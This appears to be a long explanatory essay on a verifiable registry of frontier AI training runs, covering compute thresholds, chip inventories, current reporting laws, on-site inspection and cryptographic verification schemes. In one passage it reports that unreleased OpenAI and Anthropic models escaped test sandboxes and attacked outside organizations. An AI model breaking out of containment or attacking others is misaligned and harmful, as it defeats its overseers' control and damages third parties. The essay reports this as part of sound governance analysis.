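# A registry of frontier AI training runs that states could verify

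## What a registry of training runs is and what it takes to verify one

A registry of frontier AI training runs is a record in which companies or states declare their largest AI computations and the chips that perform them. Researchers in AI policy and arms control have proposed it as a basis for agreements between rival states, especially the United States and China, which compete to build the most capable AI systems and have little reason to take each other's word. Most of the difficulty is in finding a way for each state to check whether the other's entries are true and complete.

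### Training runs and how their size is counted

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. The model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, which are useless at the start of a run. The computer feeds the model a batch of text or other data, measures how far its output is from the correct one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Training frontier models, the most capable models of their time, takes weeks or months on thousands of AI chips.

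Engineers measure the work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, say a multiplication, on real numbers as computers store them. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, and the size of a run is:

number of chips × speed of one chip × share of that speed reached in practice × time

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision usual in training. If a developer runs 100,000 of them at 40% of that speed, together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. Either way, it uses about 70 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). Because chips differ in speed, anyone counting mixed hardware has to convert it to a common unit, usually H100-equivalents.

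Real runs are this large or larger. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), most of the largest publicly known models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train by September 2025, and some had probably passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest run known at the time, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate has held, the largest runs of late 2026 use several times 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders cannot be sure, because developers often don't disclose exact figures.

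A registry would count computation rather than data or code mainly because computation is hard to hide. Code, data and finished weights fit on storage devices and copy easily, but a frontier run needs a building full of chips, a network to join them, cooling, and enough power to run it all. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, adds that computation is measurable and that few companies have much of it. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity would be worse to count because so much else runs on it.

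The registry also needs a compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a run. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Policing much smaller work would require finer measurements and would intrude on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware. The threshold is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what governments worry about, since FLOP measure only the computation used to train it.

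### A list of runs and a list of chips

The registry consists of two lists. The list of runs records who is training a model, where, when and with how many FLOP. The list of chips and sites records who owns AI chips, how many, of what type, and in which buildings.

A registry of training runs can involve declaring more sensitive information than a list of chips. In the full scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, a developer declaring its computing also declares the model's weights, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. The scheme uses technology meant to let a checker test them without seeing them. The main danger of a list of chips is that an enemy could use it to pick targets. Baker and colleagues respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

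A list of training runs without a list of chips would be nearly useless against a dishonest party, because checking every declared run would reveal nothing about undeclared ones. With the chip list, a checker can calculate how much computation the chips could have done in a given number of hours, and the declared uses must add up to that total.

That total has to cover far more than the famous AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably still used less than half. States could compare their chip list with Epoch AI's estimates of how many AI chips exist and who owns them, to which *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of who uses them. Epoch AI's *Our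 latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

One way to tie the lists together is to involve the companies that rent out computing. In a model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls promising, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the data center operator confirms the notification before giving the developer access to its machines. This catches developers who rent computing but does little about those who own their data centers, and the Board notes that developers can rent in another country.

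Lifland (2026) goes further in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposing that companies regularly report how they divide all their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. His reason is that a company can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

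### Two rivals and one threshold

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) supposes an agreement between the United States and China. Each country must declare in advance any training run above a set number of FLOP on the chips the agreement covers, and such runs must be monitored. The agreement does not cap the size of runs, but it gives each side warning of what the other is about to build.

National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical office would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with the chip inventories. If it found a discrepancy, it could request managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

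Daley acknowledges that his argument assumes both sides value warning more than surprise. A state that expects a small lead to become a lasting one has no reason to sign. For simplicity, he also leaves out the other countries that host chips, whose cooperation a real agreement would need.

Diplomacy is still well short of a registry. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at their September 2026 summit on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a further understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. Declaring training runs would be a much larger commitment, because each side would have to reveal its plans.

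### What the verifier must establish

Baker and colleagues borrow two words from computer security: the prover is the party whose declaration is under examination, and the verifier is the party that examines it. In the two-state agreement each government plays both parts. To be confident that its rival has kept the agreement, a verifier must establish four things:

1. The declared run is what the declaration describes.
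2. The declared site did no other computing that had to be declared.
3. All the chips are where the inventory puts them.
4. No undeclared site exists.

A prover can misdescribe a run by understating its size or by presenting it as something other than AI training. It can also describe one run accurately and carry out another, undeclared run in the same building. The largest data center of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs a month of the size used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023 (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The imaginary site with 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so after one declared run of 2 × 10²⁶ it has capacity for ten more runs of 10²⁶.

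The inventory matters because chips are portable. A state could move declared chips elsewhere for an undeclared use, which is called diversion. It could also acquire chips that were never listed and install them at a separate site or in an undeclared part of a data center the verifier already knows about.

These four conditions are adapted from the framework of Baker and colleagues. Their fifth condition is that the verifier tests whether an honestly declared model obeys rules about its content, such as a requirement to pass certain safety tests. A registry that requires only notice does not need that step.

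Every check has to work, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it. As Baker and colleagues argue, the arrangement is therefore roughly as good as its weakest check. If three checks would each expose a violation 95% of the time and the search for hidden sites would do so 30% of the time, the agreement would expose a cheating state about 30% of the time.

Partial violations can also add up to a full one. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a run that uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a declared site and 6 × 10²⁵ at a hidden one exceeds it, although neither part does alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier should be able to detect undeclared use down to half the threshold in each place, so that at least one part of such a run would be detectable.

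Verifiers check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that its contents are true, and complete, meaning that it omits nothing it should include. A state that accurately reports three large runs but omits a fourth has made a correct but incomplete declaration. To test correctness, verifiers check whether runs match their descriptions and whether chips are where the declaration lists them. To test completeness, they look for undeclared work at declared sites and for hidden sites.

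Checking that a registry is complete is harder than checking that its entries are correct. A verifier can test an entry by looking for evidence that contradicts it, but to test for missing entries it has to search, and a search that finds nothing may mean either that nothing is missing or that the verifier looked in the wrong place. A false entry can also point to a missing one. If the inventory lists 50,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 40,000, the entry is false, and the missing 10,000 are a good reason to look for a building that no entry lists.

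The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs around the world, has the longest experience of checking both. States declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations, partly by comparing what came in, what went out and what is left. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), written with James McKeon, explains that the core purpose is to detect promptly the diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. A state that refuses the checks is in breach, as is one caught cheating. The agency reports apparent breaches, mainly to the UN Security Council, but does not punish states itself.

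Panda complains that people who write about AI don't distinguish carefully enough between this kind of verification, which looks inside one country's civilian industry, and arms control, in which rival states check each other's weapons. The complaint applies to Daley's case, in which the parties are rival states, as in an arms control treaty, but the subject is a commercial industry, as in an IAEA inspection, where permitted and undeclared work can run on the same machines.

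### Three views of the registry

Some would register runs based on what developers report, at least at first. Several governments already have reporting rules for AI developers, and such rules can be introduced faster than new chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that sophisticated verification built into chips would take a few years to develop and reach enough of the world's hardware, so it would start with self-reporting or records that are hard to falsify. It also stresses that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

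A larger body of research starts from those outside checks. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually become confident in the results, but they say many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers with a separate data center that both sides have verified and could use for sensitive checks.

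Interest in such tools has spread beyond researchers. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing frontier development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also treats the methods as promising, though some are more mature than others.

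Some doubt that verification can support an agreement. Daley, who would like it to work, fears that better monitoring also enables better spying, which can leave less room for agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control outright. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank whose press published their paper, argues that arms control works by counting and capping a class of weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and the competition is over industrial inputs such as chips, energy and talent.

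Much of this disagreement is about questions that evidence can inform. These include whether anyone can account for chips and computing time as carefully as inspectors account for plutonium, and whether rerunning parts of a declared run would expose a false description. Others are whether sensors, or the chips themselves, can report reliably on what a data center is doing when its owner wants to deceive, and whether a rival's intelligence services would find a hidden site. Which runs the registry should cover and whether governments will admit foreign inspectors are largely political questions. Experts disagree widely about the hardware alone. Estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected for mechanisms that states could use on each other range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to impossibility.

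## The case for registration on the developer's word

A government needs no new chips, foreign inspectors or treaty to order developers to report their training runs. Supporters of a self-reported registry add that a government can't check a run it doesn't know about.

A few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that developers of models near or slightly above GPT-4's level file a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, data and known capabilities. Policymakers, they wrote, knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about the leading models, and the companies could only guess what their competitors had. Governments already register corporations, securities brokers, firms that handle nuclear material and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. They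 thought existing US law might be enough to begin.

Filing takes developers little effort because they already have most of the information. They reserve the chips well in advance, so before a large run finishes they know roughly how many FLOP it will take. EU lawmakers relied on this when they set an early deadline in the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the passage that explains the deadline by the planning such runs need.

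The filing also exposes less than the full verification scheme of Baker and colleagues, in which a developer declares its weights, training data and code. Under the 2023 proposal, the developer keeps these to itself. A spy who broke into the registry would learn the size of a run and something about the method, but could not copy the model. The registry would still hold in one place information that a spy would otherwise have to steal from several companies, so Hadfield and colleagues want it to be highly secure.

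### What developers would file

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) works out the proposal in detail. Hadfield is a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the work, so the two proposals are better treated as one argument than as two independent ones.

A developer would report its legal identity, the number of weights in the model, the FLOP used in training and later retraining, the amount and origin of the training data, and a general description of the model's design and the hardware. It would also describe how it protects the model from theft, the model's intended use, whether it has released any part of the model openly, how it monitors use, and the results of any safety tests it has run. The registry would not set standards or require particular tests.

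A model would qualify for registration if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, was trained on more than 10¹⁴ tokens (words or pieces of words), or had more than 10¹² active weights, meaning weights in use at one time. For models trained mainly on data about subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP. McKernon and colleagues chose these numbers to exclude every model released before 2024 and include the next generation. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. A new version of a registered model would need its own full entry if it were 20% larger than the previous largest version, or had used 20% more FLOP or data.

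Officials can check some of these fields against each other. As a rule of thumb, the main stage of training a language model takes about six FLOP per active weight per token, so a model with 10¹² active weights trained on 5 × 10¹³ tokens needs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer files those two figures but declares 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an official can see that something is wrong. A developer who also lowered the token count to match would pass this check.

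McKernon and colleagues would leave most of the enforcement to customers. A business that used a model above the limits would have to check that the model was registered, much as a bank has to verify who its customers are, and would face a fine if it didn't. Developers who failed to register would pay a share of their annual turnover. The government would need fewer auditors, since every large customer would have a reason to ask for proof of registration, but these customer checks would miss models that have no customers.

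The proposal copies established registries. The US Food and Drug Administration registers drugs, medical devices and the factories that make them. The EU registers chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission registers products that contain nuclear material, and the Federal Select Agent Program registers organizations that handle certain dangerous substances. These are good precedents for requiring an industry to file information but weaker precedents for trusting that information without checks, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly inspects manufacturers, and the Select Agent Program confirms disclosures with inspections and runs background checks on key people. McKernon and colleagues present their registry as a foundation on which governments could later build audits.

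### What the law requires now

Governments have already enacted parts of such a system. EA Crux Project's *Model Registries* describes the current rules as the still-fragmented skeleton of a registry. The table also includes one rule that President Trump has revoked and one voluntary pledge.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Who sees the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks after the model reaches the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will | European Commission, which must publish a list of the models |
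| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | 15 days for serious safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services; safety plans are public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | 72 hours for safety incidents | State regulators; safety plans are public |
| China's algorithm filing | A public service that could influence public opinion | 10 days after launch | Cyberspace Administration of China; basic details are public |
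| US order of 2023, revoked | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a very large computing cluster | Quarterly, in a draft rule | Commerce Department |
| White House commitment of 2026 | None | None | Company boards and auditors |

The EU comes closest to a registry of runs. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires developers to notify the Commission of these models and lets it add models that nobody has notified. Article 2, reproduced with the July 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, so American and Chinese companies that do so must file too.

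A developer that files false information with the Commission risks detection and a fine. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself if the developer's answers are insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that evaluation to include the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model, and lets the Commission make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. Employees can report violations through a confidential channel, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is an offense in itself. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers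 of general-purpose AI models*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission block a model's release as an interim measure, before it has opened formal proceedings. That goes further than the powers described by Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, who told the news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. His other point, that a ban may not matter much if the model is still available on the internet, is harder to answer.

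These powers work better against a false entry than a missing one. An evaluator who has the weights can count them, which settles one of the three figures in the calculation above. The weights don't show how many tokens the developer used, so the developer could still understate the data and the FLOP together, and the evaluator would need training logs or a witness to prove that. If the developer never notifies the Commission, there is no entry to evaluate. The Commission can designate the model once it becomes aware of it, but the Act does not give it a list of chips that would show some computing was unaccounted for.

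California and New York have safety-reporting laws, but neither requires developers to declare training runs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework every year and report serious incidents. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who raise concerns, so an employee is most likely to expose a lie. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The EU could fine the same company €15 million. New York's law allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

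China's system has a different purpose, which McKernon and colleagues describe as managing the effect of generative AI on public opinion. A provider files its name, its field of application and an assessment of its own service. Officials also test how generative services answer questions before the public can use them, which could expose a false description of a service's content controls. Filing doesn't depend on the size of the training run, so the process would not reveal that a company had understated a run or trained a model it never offered to the public.

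The United States required reports on both training runs and computing clusters for less than fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP, their plans for such training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. The owner of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed, had to report its location and total computing power. Officials could have used these reports to compare a company's declared runs with the capacity of its clusters, but the order provided no inspectors to count the chips.

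The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. In September 2024 the department proposed to make them quarterly and to have each one also cover the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reporting was too frequent to be worth the work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Reporting rules are quick to introduce partly because they need little administration, which also lets a new government drop them quickly.

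The Trump administration has since preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies will work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that a committee of each company's board is to review progress. The companies did not promise to declare their training runs. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Nobody has said who outside a company would be told if an auditor found that it had misled its board. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which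 argues for mandatory testing, objects more generally that AI labs can walk away from a voluntary framework at any time.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these rules apply once the public can use a model. McKernon and colleagues recommend the same timing because a developer can give better information at the end of its work than at the start, and because many experimental models never reach the public. They accept that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if someone steals it or it gets out of control in testing. They also note that companies register drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture, and they want governments eventually to have information about AI models during development.

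In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies reported the incidents themselves, which counts in favor of trusting developers. But the victims might have noticed the attacks anyway, so it is less clear that a company would report a training run that nobody else could see.

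The Commission began by requesting information from more than 30 AI companies. The two labs had also given it documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's summary, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office sent both labs formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests to developers in general covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The reported topics did not include how many other unreleased models a company had or how much computing it had used on them.

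On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two labs' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

The Act may not apply to either case. It exempts research, testing and development on models that the developer has not yet placed on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release. On this reading, a company could train a model with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, use it for its own research and never have to notify the Commission.

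Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. The notification deadline can start as soon as a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold, usually before training ends and long before release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a company uses only internally, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act therefore seems to cover a very large internal model. However, such a model can count as a general-purpose model with systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose model at all, and the research exclusion may mean that it isn't.

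The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption is that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act cannot be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent escapes into the real world. His argument is persuasive about escaped agents, but under it a model that stayed in its test environment would still be exempt, and a registry needs to list that model too.

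One solution is to regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Such a law could make a developer report every model it trains above a certain size, including those it doesn't plan to sell. SB 53 already requires some reporting: large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, though the summaries don't have to state the size of a run.

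For an agreement between rivals, internal models are probably the most important ones to register. Daley's agreement requires each country to declare a run before it starts, because the agreement is meant to give warning. If developers registered models only at release, the other side would learn of a model only after it was finished, and perhaps after the developer had used it for months of research.

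### What an unverified list is good for

The obvious objection is that honest developers will register and dishonest ones won't, so the registry will be accurate about the companies that worry governments least. Hadfield and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect most or all of those who comply to mean no harm. They reply that registration separates these people from those who avoid it, so the police can look harder at the second group. A duty to register also makes concealment an offense. Without one, a company that trains a huge model in secret may have broken no law.

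This is a good reply when a government wants to know what its own companies are doing, but a poor one when the government itself may be hiding something. If Beijing or Washington wanted a secret run, it could let the company leave the run out of its registry. The rival would not see the entries anyway, since most of these filings are confidential and go to the developer's home government. The EU is the exception, because foreign companies file there, but that precedent has political limits. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google under a different law in July 2026, and that Anthropic agreed only in June, after months of requests, to share its Mythos model with the EU.

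A better defense of the unverified list is that a later inspector would start from it, as IAEA inspectors start from what states declare. An inspector with a list can choose an entry, visit the site and ask for the records instead of having to search for everything. The list also commits the developer to an account before it knows which entries anyone will check. If a whistleblower or an electricity bill later contradicts that account, the false entry is itself evidence.

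The defense works only if the registry records which building a run took place in, when it ran and on which chips, because an inspector would need those details. Current filings mostly omit them. McKernon and colleagues propose collecting only general information about the hardware, in line with their rule that a registry should collect no more than it needs. The revoked US order did require the location and capacity of large clusters. Adding the site, the dates and the number of chips to each filing would take developers little effort, but it would make the registry more useful to a spy or a military planner.

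Developers would also have to keep the records behind each entry, as Daley's national laws would require. A government could ask companies to declare old runs years later, but if they had deleted the logs, an inspector could not check most of their claims.

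## The case for inspectors and instruments

An inspector with a list of declared runs still has to get into the buildings and find evidence that the owner can't easily fake. Many researchers think rival states could arrange this, and they mostly agree on the methods but disagree about which to rely on first. Some would send people into data centers soon, because the technology for checking from a distance isn't ready. Others would rely more on instruments, because a person with free access to a data center may steal secrets and can still miss a violation.

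### Access in place of missing technology

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A state can use five of them without the other state's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, estimates of electricity use, customs records and financial intelligence. Three require the other state to admit inspectors to data centers, chip factories and AI developers. At a developer, inspectors would interview staff, audit records and perhaps review code. The remaining two depend on rules for chip manufacturers, whose chips would report their location or raise an alert when used for a forbidden purpose.

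Wasil and colleagues give precedents for these methods and an example of how a state might evade each. They expect no single method to be reliable and hope that several together would cover each other's gaps. Some of the precedents are weaker than they look. After three insiders exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, the bank paid $415 million to settle and the insiders received $83 million. But a government running a secret project might be able to keep its staff from reaching a regulator, which Merrill Lynch couldn't do. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly talk to staff in person.

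A registry needs to record both the size of a data center and what it has been computing, but they also concede that a visit would probably reveal only the size unless the chips kept logs of their activity.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, servers around the world could in principle estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer their signals, but an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers. Inspectors can avoid this problem by visiting the building, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that nobody moves them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, suggests in its *Summary* of the work that such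 inspections could begin almost immediately.

Scher and Thiergart apply the same idea to what the chips are doing. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, which takes very fast connections. A finished model that answers users sends out little more than text. A verifier could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but tightly limit that group's connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

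That works for an agreement that forbids large runs, but a registry allows them once a developer has declared them. The site of a declared run would need its fast connections, so the verifier would have to check what the chips were doing in some other way. Scher and Thiergart would have operators log their chips' work and let a verifier rerun part of it on computers that both sides trust, which they say would be very difficult. They think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but most of the methods they review need years of research before they could be used.

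AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more confidently that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make an unapproved run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. This seems too optimistic, because a rack of chips looks much the same to a visitor whether it is training a model or serving one.

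### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed plan built on access is a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. That could take decades. Their draft includes a registry, but as part of a ban:

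| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report and approval by inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These numbers are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs of late 2026 probably use thousands of times the prohibited amount. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody knows at what size a run becomes dangerous, and because the FLOP needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. They would also restrict research on better training methods because it contributes to that decline.

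A developer planning a run in the middle range would submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, and they could not take any data away. These rules are much more demanding than Daley's agreement, which requires notice but not approval.

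With limits this low, the treaty would cover even small groups of chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 by calculating how much training an unmonitored cluster could do. Running at half speed in a number format that doubles the H100's usual rate, 16 chips do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate, they would reach the reporting threshold in 7.3 days and the banned level in two years.

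Within 120 days, each country would gather these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register listing the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

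The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, even by the estimates of Scher and colleagues. They expect states to register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day and clusters of 100 by about day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. They also consider setting separate deadlines, starting with the largest sites, although that would give a state more time to hide the smaller ones.

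The parties would accept continuous on-site verification at every declared facility. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If these could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues expect this rule to be necessary because current chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner get around remote monitoring. They estimate that secure monitoring built into chips is two to five years away.

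The power-off rule deals with missing technology by requiring sites that inspectors can't assess to shut down. Under most agreements, such a site keeps running while diplomats argue. Here the owner loses the use of it, and so has a strong reason to make it easy to check. A new Coalition Technical Body would decide whether verification was good enough, and an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee it. Each council member could veto the body's decisions, so as drafted, either country could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips. The other side would learn something from the veto, but the chips would keep running.

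If sanctions and diplomacy failed, parties could, as a last resort, sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data center, and other parties would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors.

### Instruments that keep secrets

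Better instruments could reduce that last cost. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, concludes that rules on what data centers compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can spread training over many small sites at little cost, algorithms improve quickly, and militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that an agreement might also have to cover.

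Their scheme uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment, often a hash, is a short fingerprint of some data that reveals nothing useful about the data but changes if they change. The check would work like this:

1. As the prover's data center runs a job, trusted hardware makes commitments to the code, the data and the model's weights, and the verifier receives them.
2. Later, the prover sends the actual code, data and weights, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both states built and guard together.
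3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the earlier commitments, so the prover can't substitute a more innocent job.
4. They run the verifier's tests on it, and only the results leave the building.

The verifying state can run its tests without seeing the model or revealing the tests to the proving state. For a registry, the test could simply check whether the code and data account for the FLOP that the developer declared.

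The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network that would record all the traffic. The researchers are wary of adding new functions to the chips. Inspectors can't examine the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it, so each state would worry about what else the other had built in. New chips would also take years to replace old ones. Devices outside the chip can be simpler, and the two states could make them together in an older type of factory. The researchers think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months of focused work. That may be true of a single device, but they say the difficulty, cost and time of installing the network version everywhere are still unclear.

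They consider inspectors and interviews quick to organize but too unreliable, and too much of a security risk, for an agreement to depend on them alone. Baker and colleagues are less dismissive and treat these methods as layers that could back up the hardware. In principle, each of their six layers could verify compliance by itself if states fully built it:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
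|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log what the chips run, for confidential analysis | States may not trust the suppliers and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use, for example, to check that declared work adds up to the site's total | Analysts need separate computers that both sides trust |
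| Whistleblower programs | Give staff a protected way to report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Expose inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

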